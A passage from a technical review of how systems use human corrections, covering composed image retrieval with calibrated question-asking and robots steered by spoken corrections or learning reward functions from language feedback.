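The right weights depend on how much information "like this" conveys. In the shop with 64 shoes, four of the five bits in "like this but smaller" came from assuming that the colour and style were already right. Zheng and colleagues tested different weights on CIRCO, a benchmark that accepts several correct images for each query. They measured mean average precision over the top five results, which is highest when correct images come first.

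| Basis for the final ranking | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Preservation only | 31.0% |
| Requested change only | 37.7% |
| 70% change, 30% preservation | 39.8% |

The stated change was therefore a better guide than resemblance to the reference image, but using both worked best. The test may understate the value of resemblance, because the system had already used resemblance to choose the 20 images.

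*Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses one multimodal language model to turn the image and the text into a single vector. The search returns the images with the most similar vectors. Training uses triples of a reference image, a modification text and a target image, and it makes the combined vector of the reference image and text more similar to the target's vector and less similar to those of other images.

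Moon and colleagues also add eight vectors inside the model, which are trained to predict the target's visual details from the reference image, the text and a very coarse layout of the target. This encourages the model to work out the result of the edit before it produces the search vector. On CIRR, a benchmark of everyday photos, the full system ranked the labelled target first for 56.6% of queries, compared with 53.7% when the researchers left out the eight vectors but kept the extra training data.

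### Dialogues that move towards the target

Single-turn benchmarks can't show whether a system makes good use of a second or third correction. Multi-turn datasets exist, but Takeda, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *CIRCLED* that the dialogues in these datasets are often inconsistent. Multi-turn FashionIQ, for example, joins single-turn examples about clothes into chains. Each comment describes the next picture in the chain, which may look nothing like the final target. The target may be a black dress, while the comments ask for a strap or several colours and the reference images show colourful dresses.

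A system that follows such comments closely can move away from the target. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the feedback is biased, because the comments can fit a wrong target better than the true one.

CIRCLED is a dataset of 22,608 dialogues with two to six turns each, about clothes and everyday scenes. Each dialogue begins with a reference image and a human comment from an existing single-turn dataset. If a search doesn't rank the target high enough, the researchers take a new reference image from the results. A language model then writes a comment on how the target differs from it. Every dialogue has to meet two conditions:

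- **Consistency.** If the target has rank $r_l$ after turn $l$, then $r_{l+1} \le r_l + 30$. The target may therefore slip by at most 30 places in one turn.
- **Diversity.** A text encoder measures the similarity of every pair of comments in the dialogue, and all the values have to be below 0.8. This excludes dialogues that keep repeating the same request.

The consistency rule alone is lenient, because it would allow a target to slip 150 places over six turns. Takeda and colleagues also filter the dialogues by whether the search succeeds. Every comment refers to the same target, so they can measure a system's progress after each turn instead of only at the end.

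The dialogues are less realistic in other ways. Only the first comment comes from a person, and the comments average 19 words, compared with about five in the original FashionIQ. The filters remove dialogues in which a comment sends the search far off course, although real users sometimes write such comments. Every system is tested with the same reference images, so a system gets no credit for choosing pictures that draw better comments, which Guo and colleagues' look-ahead training was meant to teach.

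### When many images fit the correction

A comment can describe the target accurately and still fit many other images. Zheng and colleagues describe a query that pairs a photo of a dog with a request for "a different breed of dog facing left on grass". Their system wrote a suitable caption, but the labelled target wasn't among its first 50 results. Many other photos fit the request equally well.

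The same problem arises when the target photo contains details that the user didn't mention. Suppose someone asks for the same dress in blue, and the labelled target shows a model wearing a necklace. A photo of the blue dress on a model without a necklace satisfies the request just as well, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

The usual measure, *Recall@K*, is the share of queries for which the labelled target is among the first $K$ results. If 50 images satisfy a request equally well, a system that finds all 50 and ranks them at random will put the labelled one first 2% of the time and among the first ten 20% of the time. Using a single label can also harm training, because the system learns to push the other 49 valid images, called *false negatives*, away from the query.

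Moon and colleagues provide some evidence of how often images counted as wrong actually fit the modification text. They took images that a search had ranked above the labelled target and asked a language model to adapt the text to fit them. In samples of 100 queries, the model left the text unchanged in 27% of cases from CIRR and 33% from FashionIQ. The text may already have fitted many of these images, although the model may also have missed some differences.

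Scores also rise when researchers revise the benchmarks to deal with ambiguous examples. Moon and colleagues' system ranked the target first for 69.0% of queries on a refined version of CIRR, compared with 56.6% on the original. Other systems also scored higher. Ambiguity may not explain the whole difference, since the original benchmarks have other flaws.

One remedy is to label more images as correct, as CIRCO does, with an average of about 4.5 per query. Another is to write longer modification texts. For *TEMA*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the reference and target images and describe the differences in detail, and people then checked the results. The average text grew from about 25 tokens (word fragments) to 153 in FashionIQ, and from 13 to 319 in CIRR.

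Longer texts specify the target more fully but are harder for a system to use. The researchers' own system found the target among its first ten results for 53.0% of the original FashionIQ queries and 50.6% of the longer ones. Real shoppers are also unlikely to type so much, and may not know every detail in advance. A search system therefore needs some way to recognise an underspecified correction.

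### A set that contains the target

Search systems can give each image a probability of being the target, but these probabilities are often wrong. If a system is overconfident, images it gives a total probability of 90% may contain the target only 70% of the time. *Conformal prediction* corrects for this by using past searches with known targets. It returns a set of images that contains the target with a probability the designer chooses, such as 90%.

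Suppose the shop has records of 99 such searches. For each one, the software lists the shoes from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the target. The total is that search's score. The score is low if the target was near the top of the list and high if it was near the bottom. In symbols, the score of a query $q$ with target $I_T$ is

$$V(q, I_T) = \sum_{I:\ p(I \mid q)\, \ge\, p(I_T \mid q)} p(I \mid q)$$

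The software then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th lowest, say 0.95, as its threshold. For a new search, it returns every shoe whose running total is at most 0.95.

| Shoe | Probability | Running total | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Oxford | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Brown Oxford | 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Black loafer | 0.12 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Brown loafer | 0.05 | 0.97 | No |
| Black boot | 0.03 | 1.00 | No |

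The new search also has a score, though the software can't compute it without knowing the target. If the new search is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the target is in the set. This is true no matter how inaccurate the probabilities are. With $n$ past searches and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

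Inaccurate probabilities make the sets larger. A set may contain 40 shoes because the request was vague, or because the software is bad at recognising what the shopper asked for. So the size of the set measures the software's uncertainty, only part of which comes from the shopper's words.

The 90% is also an average over all searches, so the sets might contain the target 99% of the time for requests about colour but only 70% for requests about the background. *Mondrian* conformal prediction reduces this problem by using a separate threshold for each type of request.

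### Asking questions until the set is small

Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction*, use the size of the set to decide whether to ask the user a question. If $C$ is the final set and $m_{\text{stop}}$ is the number of questions before the system returns it, their objective is

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}[m_{\text{stop}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(I_T \in C) \ge 1-\alpha$$

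The system should ask as few questions as possible on average while keeping the target image in the final set with a chosen probability, here 90%. It returns the set if it contains five images or fewer, and otherwise asks a question. After three questions, it returns the set whatever its size.

The questions concern what should stay the same, what may change, the viewpoint and the background. A multimodal language model turns these topics into specific questions, such as whether the background should stay the same. For each image in the set, it also predicts how a user who wanted that image would answer. The system then chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in its uncertainty about the target:

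$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = H(p) - \sum_r P(r \mid a)\, H(p \mid a, r)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, $p$ is the current set of probabilities, $a$ is the question and $r$ is a possible answer. As with comparisons, the best yes-or-no question splits the remaining probability evenly.

After the user answers, the system lowers the probability of images for which the model predicted a different answer. It never multiplies a probability by less than 0.05, so one wrong prediction can't eliminate the target. It also adds the question and answer to the query and searches again.

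Tran and colleagues report that the target image came first 58.4% of the time before any questions, 74.2% after one question and 91.3% after three. These rankings were within a small group of similar images from CIRR, not the whole collection. However, all six of the paper's results tables are labelled "PLACEHOLDER", so these figures aren't evidence that the method works.

### Why the guarantee fails after a question

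In *Show, Don't Ask*, the same researchers (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) point out a flaw in the guarantee. The threshold comes from searches in which nobody had answered a question. Once the system has chosen a question and used the answer to update its probabilities, the new search is no longer the same kind of search, so the argument about 100 equally likely places fails.

For example, suppose 40 images are equally likely and the system asks a question that should divide them into two groups of 20. After the answer, it multiplies the probabilities of the non-matching group by 0.05, which leaves the matching group with about 95.2% of the total probability. If the model predicts the wrong answer for the true target in one search out of five, the target ends up in the non-matching group in those searches. The running totals for that group start above 0.952, so a threshold of 0.95 excludes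 the target, and the set contains it at most 80% of the time.

Tran and colleagues report a similar decline on CIRR. The share of sets that contained the target fell from 90.2% before any interaction to 82.4% after two rounds and 79.0% after three. For the worst type of query, it fell to 68.1%. These figures also need caution, because six rows of another table in the paper exactly match rows in the earlier placeholder table, but the theoretical objection doesn't depend on the figures.

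To restore the guarantee, Tran and colleagues recalculate the threshold after each round. They give more weight to past searches that resemble the current one in how likely the user's choices would have been. Their proof requires an accurate model of how people choose, and the guarantee weakens as that model gets worse. The model is also hard to apply because its formula depends on how similar each option is to the user's target, which the system doesn't know for a live user.

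Another difficulty is that the system stops early only when a set is small. Even if 90% of the sets after each round contain the target, the small ones could contain it less often, because they may come from searches in which the system is overconfident.

A simpler repair would be to calibrate on complete dialogues. People with known targets would answer the system's questions until it stopped, and the researchers would set the threshold from the final scores. If the rules for asking and stopping stayed the same, new users would go through the same process as the earlier ones, and the original argument would apply again. The drawback is having to collect those dialogues.

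### Showing pictures instead of asking

Tran and colleagues also replace the questions with pictures. They argue that words are a poor way to settle fine differences in appearance. If a user asks to see an object "from the other side", for example, the question "change the viewpoint?" doesn't establish which side they mean. The earlier method's evaluation also risks being circular. A language model predicts the answers when the system chooses its questions, and another language model plays the user in most of the tests, so good results might show only that the two models agree.

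The new system, CLARA, divides the remaining images into groups that differ in visible ways. It chooses up to four groups that cover the likely targets without being too similar to each other. An image generator then draws an example of each, and the user clicks the one closest to what they want. CLARA shows a real image from the collection beside each drawing. It searches using only real images, so a drawing of a nonexistent shoe can't appear in the results.

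Reducing 40 equally likely images to five takes three bits, which requires at least three yes-or-no questions. A choice among four pictures can provide two bits, so two clicks could be enough. Because the user supplies the clicks, there is no need to predict answers in words. To adjust its threshold, CLARA still needs a model of how people choose between pictures.

In a study with 30 people and 600 queries, Tran and colleagues report that the system found the target within two rounds 86.5% of the time with pictures and 83.2% with questions. The gap was largest for viewpoint, at 84.8% with pictures and 76.0% with questions. These results need independent confirmation because of the problem with the paper's other figures.

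CLARA still starts with a correction such as "make it more formal", but then has the user compare pictures to settle what remains unclear. This works only if the pictures differ in a way that matters to the user. Tran and colleagues report that the most common failure is a panel of nearly identical pictures, which gives the user little basis for choosing.

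## Steering a robot with spoken corrections

A robot that misreads a correction may knock over a cup, whereas a shopper whose correction is misread just sees the wrong boot and can try again. The person is also speaking while the arm moves, so the robot has to infer the direction, distance and timing from a few words.

Three systems from 2023 and 2024 use spoken corrections differently. LILAC uses a correction to change what a joystick does, but does not retain it afterward. OLAF uses corrections to replace the robot's recorded actions with what it should have done, then retrains the robot on the revised record. Yell At Your Robot has the robot follow corrections immediately and later trains it to generate the same commands itself.

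### Words that change what a joystick does

Some people with limited mobility control a robot arm with a joystick on their wheelchair. The joystick has two axes, but the gripper can move in three directions and rotate in three more, so the user has to keep switching between modes. Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, tackled this with *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a learned model control the robot together. Their system, LILAC, computes each movement as

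$$a = Bz$$

Here $z$ is the joystick's position (two numbers) and $a$ is the gripper's change in position and rotation (six numbers). The matrix $B$ links the two. A small neural network calculates $B$ from the user's latest words and the positions of the robot and the objects.

Suppose the user says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf". Pushing the joystick left may then move the gripper up and towards the shelf in one motion. If the book arrives at a slight angle, no joystick movement will straighten it, so the user says "tilt down a little bit". The network calculates a new $B$, and pushing left now changes only the tilt. Once the book is straight, the user presses a button to cancel the correction. LILAC uses the spoken correction to set the direction of motion, while the user controls the distance and timing with the joystick, so the system doesn't need to calculate how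 far "a little bit" is.

The network learned from 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and a small set of demonstrated corrections, which took under two hours to record. GPT-3 sorted the phrases by whether their meaning depended on the objects in the scene. "Towards the blue marker" depends on where the marker is, but "tilt down" means the same thing wherever the objects are, so one example of it was enough.

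Twelve university students tried LILAC on five desk tasks: throwing away crumpled paper, moving a marker into a tin, opening a drawer by a small knob, shelving a book with a few millimetres to spare, and watering a plant (with marbles for water). Each student did three of the tasks, twice each, with LILAC and with two alternatives, the same kind of joystick control without corrections and a robot that worked alone after a single instruction. Students using LILAC did significantly better (p < 0.05) at grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task, but not at reaching the object. They also rated LILAC significantly higher on six of seven survey questions.

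The robot working alone was a weak baseline, because such systems usually need far more than 50 demonstrations. The joystick without corrections is the fairer comparison, but some of the gain over it may have little to do with language. Cui and colleagues noticed that some students did most of a task in correction mode, moving the robot along one axis at a time, which they could also have done with buttons.

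LILAC doesn't learn from its users. If the next book arrives at the same angle, the user has to say "tilt down" again.

### Turning a late remark into training data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, wanted the robot to stop repeating the mistake. Their system, OLAF, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task. When the user thinks it is going to fail, they press a stop button and type what it should have done, such as "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left."
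2. OLAF marks the last stretch of movement before the stop as the likely mistake, because people take about one to two seconds to notice an error and react.
3. GPT-4 receives the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, the user's correction, and a list of small movements, each along or around a single axis. It picks the movement that best fits the correction.
4. OLAF adds that movement to every action in the marked stretch, which turns the mistake into an example of what the robot should have done.
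5. The robot's policy trains on these edited recordings together with the original demonstrations.

The policy learns to link the edited movements to what its cameras saw at the time, since a correction like "move to your left" would be wrong if the sauce were on the right.

Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, such as fitting a square nut onto a rod and threading. They used 50 demonstrations and 100 further attempts per task. A computer science student with no robotics experience wrote the corrections. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks.

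| What the policy trained on | Average success |
|---|---|
| The robot's own attempts, unedited | 46.0% |
| Attempts edited by GPT-4 without the user's words | 55.4% |
| Attempts edited using short corrections ("Move closer to the cup") | 57.4% |
| Attempts edited using detailed corrections that name a direction | 63.8% |

More than half of the 17.8-point gain therefore came without words. GPT-4 had the task, the positions and the moment when the user stopped the robot, which was often enough to guess a better movement. Most of this wordless gain came from one task, which involved a coffee machine. Short corrections added only two points, since they mostly repeated a goal that GPT-4 already had, while detailed ones added about eight. The stop button signals only that something is wrong, so the difference between the second row and the last roughly measures what a good correction adds to that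 signal.

On a real arm, success rose from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another, with 34 attempts each. In these tests the user also took over the arm and repaired its mistakes by hand. The comparison policy learned from the same repairs, but it imitated the whole recording, including the mistakes. If the robot had dropped a can and the user had picked it up, that policy learned both to drop the can and to pick it up.

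Verbal corrections add less to a stronger baseline. In simulation, Liu and colleagues also tried an existing method that gives extra weight to the human's repairs and little to the moments before them. It averaged 87.4%, and adding OLAF's edits raised this to 88.3%. Verbal corrections seem most useful when nobody can take over the arm, as is usual in a home.

### Training the robot to correct itself

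*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the robot's control between two policies. A *high-level policy* uses the camera images to choose a command in words, such as "pick up the bag". A *low-level policy* turns the command and the images into movements of two arms. Because the commands are in words, a user can override them by speaking. When the user says "move a bit to the left", that command goes straight to the low-level policy in place of the high-level policy's own.

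The system also records the correction with the images from that moment and the two seconds before it. The researchers later fine-tune the high-level policy on these records, so that it learns to issue the correction itself in similar situations. The low-level policy doesn't change. It already learned phrases like "a bit to the left" from demonstrations, so the system doesn't need the step in OLAF where GPT-4 translated such phrases into motor positions. The people recording those demonstrations narrated them aloud and pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. The researchers could then cut out the mistakes just before each correction.

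The robot performed three tasks. In the first, it packed a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag, with about two millimetres of clearance for the tape holder. In the others, it scooped ingredients into a bag of trail mix and scrubbed sticky gummy bears off a plate. Each test had 20 trials. The researchers measured success at every stage of a task, so the table gives the gains as ranges across the stages.

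| Task | Final-stage success before corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning, with nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three items | 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
| Trail mix with three ingredients | 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Cleaning the plate | 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections, although its training data contained them. Afterwards, it sent the low-level policy corrections such as "open the gripper wider" before a second grasp, or "wiggle" when an object had caught on the bag. For bag packing and plate cleaning, the fine-tuned policy kept most of the improvement that came from a person's live corrections. Trail mix gained less, perhaps because the robot can't undo a spill, so the correction has to come before the mistake.

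The speakers had no background in robotics research, but they were operators who also recorded demonstrations. They probably knew which phrases worked on the robot, so newcomers might correct it less effectively.

### Open-ended remarks and longer tasks

Later systems use much larger pretrained models in both roles. The low-level policy is now usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is trained first on images and text and then to output robot movements.

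Yell At Your Robot could handle only corrections like those in its data. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, wanted a robot that could also understand remarks like "that's not trash" or "leave it alone". They had few recordings of such remarks, so they showed a vision-language model a scene and the command the robot had followed there, and asked it to invent something a user might have said to prompt that command. They then trained the high-level policy on these invented remarks.

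For each method, an evaluator who didn't know which system was running scored 20 trials each of clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries. On average, Hi Robot's commands matched the user's wishes over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a larger model that wasn't trained on the robot's data. GPT-4o once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". A high-level policy trained without the invented remarks ignored clarifications such as "this is not trash". Hi Robot interprets corrections better than its predecessor, but the study didn't train it on what users said.

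*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-level design for a surgical robot that worked on a lifelike model. According to Periop Leader (2025), the robot adjusted its movements when told to "move the left arm a bit to the left".

The company Physical Intelligence returned to learning from speech with a more capable robot. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had a person talk the robot through kitchen tasks for which they had collected no robot data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They trained a high-level policy on the transcripts. On five tasks, the robot working alone roughly matched its performance with a live coach. Most of the coach's sentences were next steps rather than corrections, but the result supports the central idea of Yell At Your Robot, that people can teach a new task by talking if the low-level policy can follow enough different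 commands.

Another option is to store the lesson as text. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top" updates a written skill file, and the system generates a new policy from that file. People correct a robot as it stands a cup upright on a table, and the experiment then tests whether the file helps the robot stand a box upright on a shelf.

### One sentence as a measured push

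The most detailed recent test of verbal correction goes back to not learning at all. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, left the VLA unchanged and asked which of its failures a single sentence could repair. A person watches a failed attempt and writes, for example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into four parts:

- the axis (vertical)
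- the direction (down)
- the amount ("more")
- the time window (from 1 to 2 seconds after the start)

On later attempts, the system adds a downward push to the robot's own movements during that second. The push grows and then fades, and the VLA does the rest by itself.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm after moving its base, which made it miss its grasps. For each failing run of ten trials, they wrote one correction, which took 40 to 80 seconds, and reused it throughout the run.

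| Task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place, same object (two conditions) | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
| Pick-and-place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In simulation, 65 of 139 failed attempts on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones succeeded when retried with corrections. These figures are less convincing because the researchers retried only the failures and didn't retry any without corrections for comparison. Some of those attempts might have succeeded the second time anyway.

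Retrying only failures also hides the harm a correction can do. When the researchers applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failures but ruined eight of the 41 successes. The correction was right for the attempt the person had watched but was applied too broadly.

The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves and knew how the system would read them. They also had GPT-5 mini watch the same failures and write corrections in the same form, but its corrections rescued none of them in up to ten tries. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people contribute a sense of how large an error was and when it happened. Their conclusion is plausible, but they tried only one small model with a simple prompt. They do cite tests in which the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot directly, understood tasks but still misjudged heights,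 angles and timing.

### Whose right, and how far

When a person faces a robot, the person's right is the robot's left. Suppose the gripper can move in six directions (left, right, forward, back, up and down), and the user is equally likely to want any of them. If the robot knows whose right is meant, the word "right" provides about 2.6 bits. If it can't tell, two directions remain and the word provides about 1.6 bits. If the robot guesses wrong, it moves the arm the opposite way, and a system that learns from the correction will learn the opposite of what the user wants.

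When LILAC's users said "rotate" or "tilt", some meant it from their own point of view and others from the robot's. The user who told OLAF to move "to your left" avoided this ambiguity by specifying the robot's left.

Words for positions cause similar trouble. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on unfamiliar instructions in simulation. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misread a relative position. Asked for "the middle bowl", it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle bowl in the row on the table. Users avoid this problem when they choose between two video clips of the robot instead.

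Amounts are hard for a different reason. "A little" may mean two millimetres when the robot is fitting a tape holder into a bag and ten centimetres when it is reaching across a table. Each system settles the matter in its own way:

- In LILAC, the user moves the joystick until the result looks right.
- In OLAF, GPT-4 chooses from steps of a fixed size, so "a little lower" and "much lower" can produce the same training example.
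- In Yell At Your Robot, the low-level policy learns the usual size from demonstrations in which people used similar phrases.
- Kwon and colleagues set "slightly" to between 30% and 50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" to between 50% and 80%, and "much" to between 80% and 100%. They chose these ranges after a few trials in simulation, and another robot would need different ones.

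LILAC's approach is the most reliable because the user can see the effect of a correction and stop. But it requires the user to hold the controls every time.

*RoboPrompt* (2026) argues that language alone often can't express the fine spatial and motion detail needed to steer a robot. For example, "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle. Ai and colleagues therefore also give the robot a generated picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which improved its performance on the coached tasks.

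### Which moment a remark refers to

By the time a person says "no, lower", the robot has moved past the point they meant to correct. The robot in Yell At Your Robot recorded its joint positions 50 times a second, so a two-second delay covers 100 readings. A learner that applies the correction to the latest reading may change a movement that was fine.

To account for the delay between a mistake and the user's stop, OLAF assumes that the mistake lies in a fixed stretch before the stop. This works when a gripper has just veered off course, but fails when the real error came earlier. If a robot grips a book badly and the trouble shows only at the shelf, OLAF would change how the robot approaches the shelf and leave the bad grip in the training data. OLAF also applies the same edit to every action within the stretch. This probably does little harm on short errors, since asking GPT-4 about each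 action separately raised success on the square-nut task only from 59.0% to 60.7%, within the variation between training runs.

Kwon and colleagues have the person say when the correction applies, so there is no need to guess the timing for the attempt they watched. But the same push at the same second helps later attempts only if the robot makes the same mistake at that time. The method fixed nine of ten failures on a drawer task that went wrong in much the same way each time, and did worst on a task that failed differently each time.

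A remark can also refer to an earlier one. LILAC processes only the latest remark, so it can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way".

### Commands the robot can't carry out

A robot can understand a correction and still be unable to carry it out. In the Yell At Your Robot experiments, a person giving live corrections was close to an ideal high-level policy, yet the robot still often failed. Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress had to come from the low-level policy. In Hi Robot's tests, by contrast, the low-level policy carried out an expert's typed commands almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong command. The tasks differed, and Hi Robot's low-level policy was a newer VLA.

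The form of the correction can also be an obstacle. Kwon and colleagues' system can push the gripper along an axis, but it cannot represent "the other bowl". Over 70% of the failing instructions in their simulations involved a wrong object, a misread position or an abandoned plan, none of which a push would have fixed.

A robot may fail to carry out a clear, familiar command because of when the command arrives. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested instructions rather than corrections on 120 simulated tasks. VLAs carried out fully specified commands more reliably when they received them one at a time and started from a familiar position. Users usually give corrections when the arm is somewhere it shouldn't be, where the policy has had the least training.

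If a user gives good advice that the low-level policy can't follow, fine-tuning on it will teach the high-level policy to repeat it, and the robot will fail in the same place despite the better command. One remedy is to record whether each correction worked before training on it. Another is to widen the range of commands the low-level policy can follow, which is the aim of *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026).

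## Learning a person's preferences from corrections and from choices

LILAC and Yell At Your Robot turn a correction into a better movement or a better command. Neither estimates the user's reward function, so neither can score a path that nobody has commented on. In 2024, Yang and colleagues built a system that learns a reward function from corrections. They compared corrections with choices by having the same people teach the same robot once by correcting it and once by choosing between its attempts.

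### Adding a phrase to a movement

The system represents robot trajectories and phrases as vectors in one shared space. To train it, the researchers put together triples, each with two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A, such as "move faster". The phrase doesn't imply that B is better, since a user may want a slow robot. One network converts the trajectories into vectors $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$, and the language model T5 converts the phrase into a vector $\psi$. Training minimises

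$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi^{\top}(\phi_B-\phi_A)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that the Bradley-Terry model applies to a difference in reward. The loss is small when $\psi$ points in the same direction as the step from A to B.

After training, the system interprets a correction by adding the phrase's vector to the trajectory's vector, for example when the robot passes close to a stove and the user types "move farther from the stove". The sum, $\phi+\psi$, represents an improved trajectory that the robot has never performed and perhaps can't perform. Training discourages trajectory vectors longer than 1 and keeps phrase vectors close to that length, so the sum can fall well outside the region where real trajectories lie. Phrase vectors of nearly equal length also leave little room to distinguish "a bit farther" from "much farther".

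Yang and colleagues tested the space on trajectories and phrases held out of training, measuring how often the phrase's vector pointed broadly the right way. Chance would give 50%. The rate was 84.9% in a simulated cube-lifting task and 82.9% in a button-pressing task, but it fell to 76% and 73% when they left T5 unchanged and trained only the trajectory network. Even the better version got about one example in six backwards. If the vector for a particular phrase consistently points the wrong way, the learned reward will move in the wrong direction whenever a user types that phrase.

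### One correction as many comparisons

A correction provides one *explicit* comparison, because the user presumably prefers the trajectory they imagine to the one they saw. Their choice of what to mention adds *implicit* comparisons, in which they also prefer the imagined trajectory to those that other phrases would have produced.

For each correction, Yang and colleagues sample $k$ unspoken phrases from a stored list and build an imagined trajectory for each. Let $\tau_i$ be the trajectory on display, $\hat\tau_i$ the version the user asked for, and $\tilde\tau_{i,j}$ the versions that the unspoken phrases would have produced. After $n$ corrections, the reward function is the one that minimises

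$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log P(\hat\tau_i\succ\tau_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(\hat\tau_i\succ\tilde\tau_{i,j})\Big)$$

Each probability comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The method resembles reward-rational choice, with the stored list as the set of things the person could have said.

To see how much the implicit comparisons add, suppose that only speed and distance from the stove matter, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. The user can say "faster", "slower", "farther" or "closer", and says "farther". The explicit comparison shows that the weight on distance is positive, which rules out half of the possible preferences. The implicit comparisons with "faster" and "slower" show that distance matters more to the user than going faster or slower, which rules out half of the rest. If the user makes no mistakes, the correction provides two bits of information, the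 most that a choice among four phrases can provide. Sampling a hundred phrases would add a hundred terms to the formula but no more information if each phrase expressed one of the same four wishes.

The implicit comparisons can mislead when the robot already does well at what the user cares about most. A user who cares far more about speed than distance may see the robot move at the right speed but pass a little too close to the stove. They will say "farther", and the formula will count this as evidence that distance matters more. What people mention depends on how much each aspect matters and how far it is from ideal. A flexible reward network might learn from many corrections that extra speed stops being useful at some point, but it can't learn that from a single correction.

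In simulation, this caused no serious trouble. The simulated users took both importance and the remaining gap into account, and training on both kinds of comparison worked better than training on either alone. The system also learned their preferences faster from corrections than from ordinary comparisons. But the researchers had programmed these users to favour the change that would gain the most reward, while real people may name whatever is easiest to notice or put into words.

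### Ten people, a spoon and a pan

For the trial with people, Yang and colleagues set up a robot arm in front of a model kitchen. The arm had to pick up a spoon from the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Ten people each gave 20 corrections and made 20 comparisons; half started with corrections and half with comparisons. After every five answers, they watched and rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

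Survey scores on matters such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it averaged 23.9% higher for corrections than for comparisons. Participants also took 11.3% less time per answer with corrections, including typing. Their ratings of the robot's best trajectory, taken over the whole session, were significantly higher with corrections (p < 0.05). When the researchers asked which aspects of each method were satisfactory, comparisons did better on one of the three.

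| Participants who found the method | Corrections | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Comparisons probably felt more convenient because people could answer with a click and didn't have to think about wording. For a correction, people watched one trajectory instead of two, but they then had to think of something to say, and the time this took varied widely.

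A study with ten people and one task can't establish the size of the advantage. Ratings fell between the fifth and tenth corrections, which Yang and colleagues attribute to chance or to people being more lenient at first. The same ten people had also taken part in an earlier experiment, in which they improved the robot's movements by typing corrections. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* that this may have biased the results. Since the participants had already practised giving corrections, any bias may well have favoured that method.

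The time saving also excludes the time spent preparing the labelled phrases that the system needs before anyone can use it. For the kitchen, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories and matched them with 496 sentences about three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan, and its success with the spoon. Users could type anything, but the system had learned to connect words with movement for only those features, so it had no basis for interpreting a complaint that the spoon was banging against the wall. A user making comparisons could have picked the quieter attempt, although the learner would still have needed some way to detect the noise. One labelled dataset can serve many users, so this preparation matters less for a product than for a single trial.

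Hirota and colleagues later had the system show the trajectory that it predicts will draw the most informative correction, instead of a random one. To predict what the user might say, the system assumes that a phrase is more likely the better it matches the difference between the user's ideal trajectory and the one shown. Unlike the implicit comparisons, this assumption accounts for how far each aspect of the trajectory is from ideal. But the system uses it only to choose trajectories, and still trains its reward network on the explicit and implicit comparisons. In a new trial with ten people, choosing trajectories this way raised subjective scores by 8.31% over random selection.

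### What people say when nobody tells them how

Yang and colleagues asked for one kind of message, whereas Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people say whatever they liked. In their online game, a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher who knew what each shape was worth sent chat messages after every round. Across 104 pairs, 63% of rounds contained praise or criticism, such as "Not a good move", and 34% contained a description, such as "I think Yellow is bad". Describing what was valuable was easier than specifying a better route, and only 6% of rounds contained anything like "Top left would have been better", the closest type to a correction.

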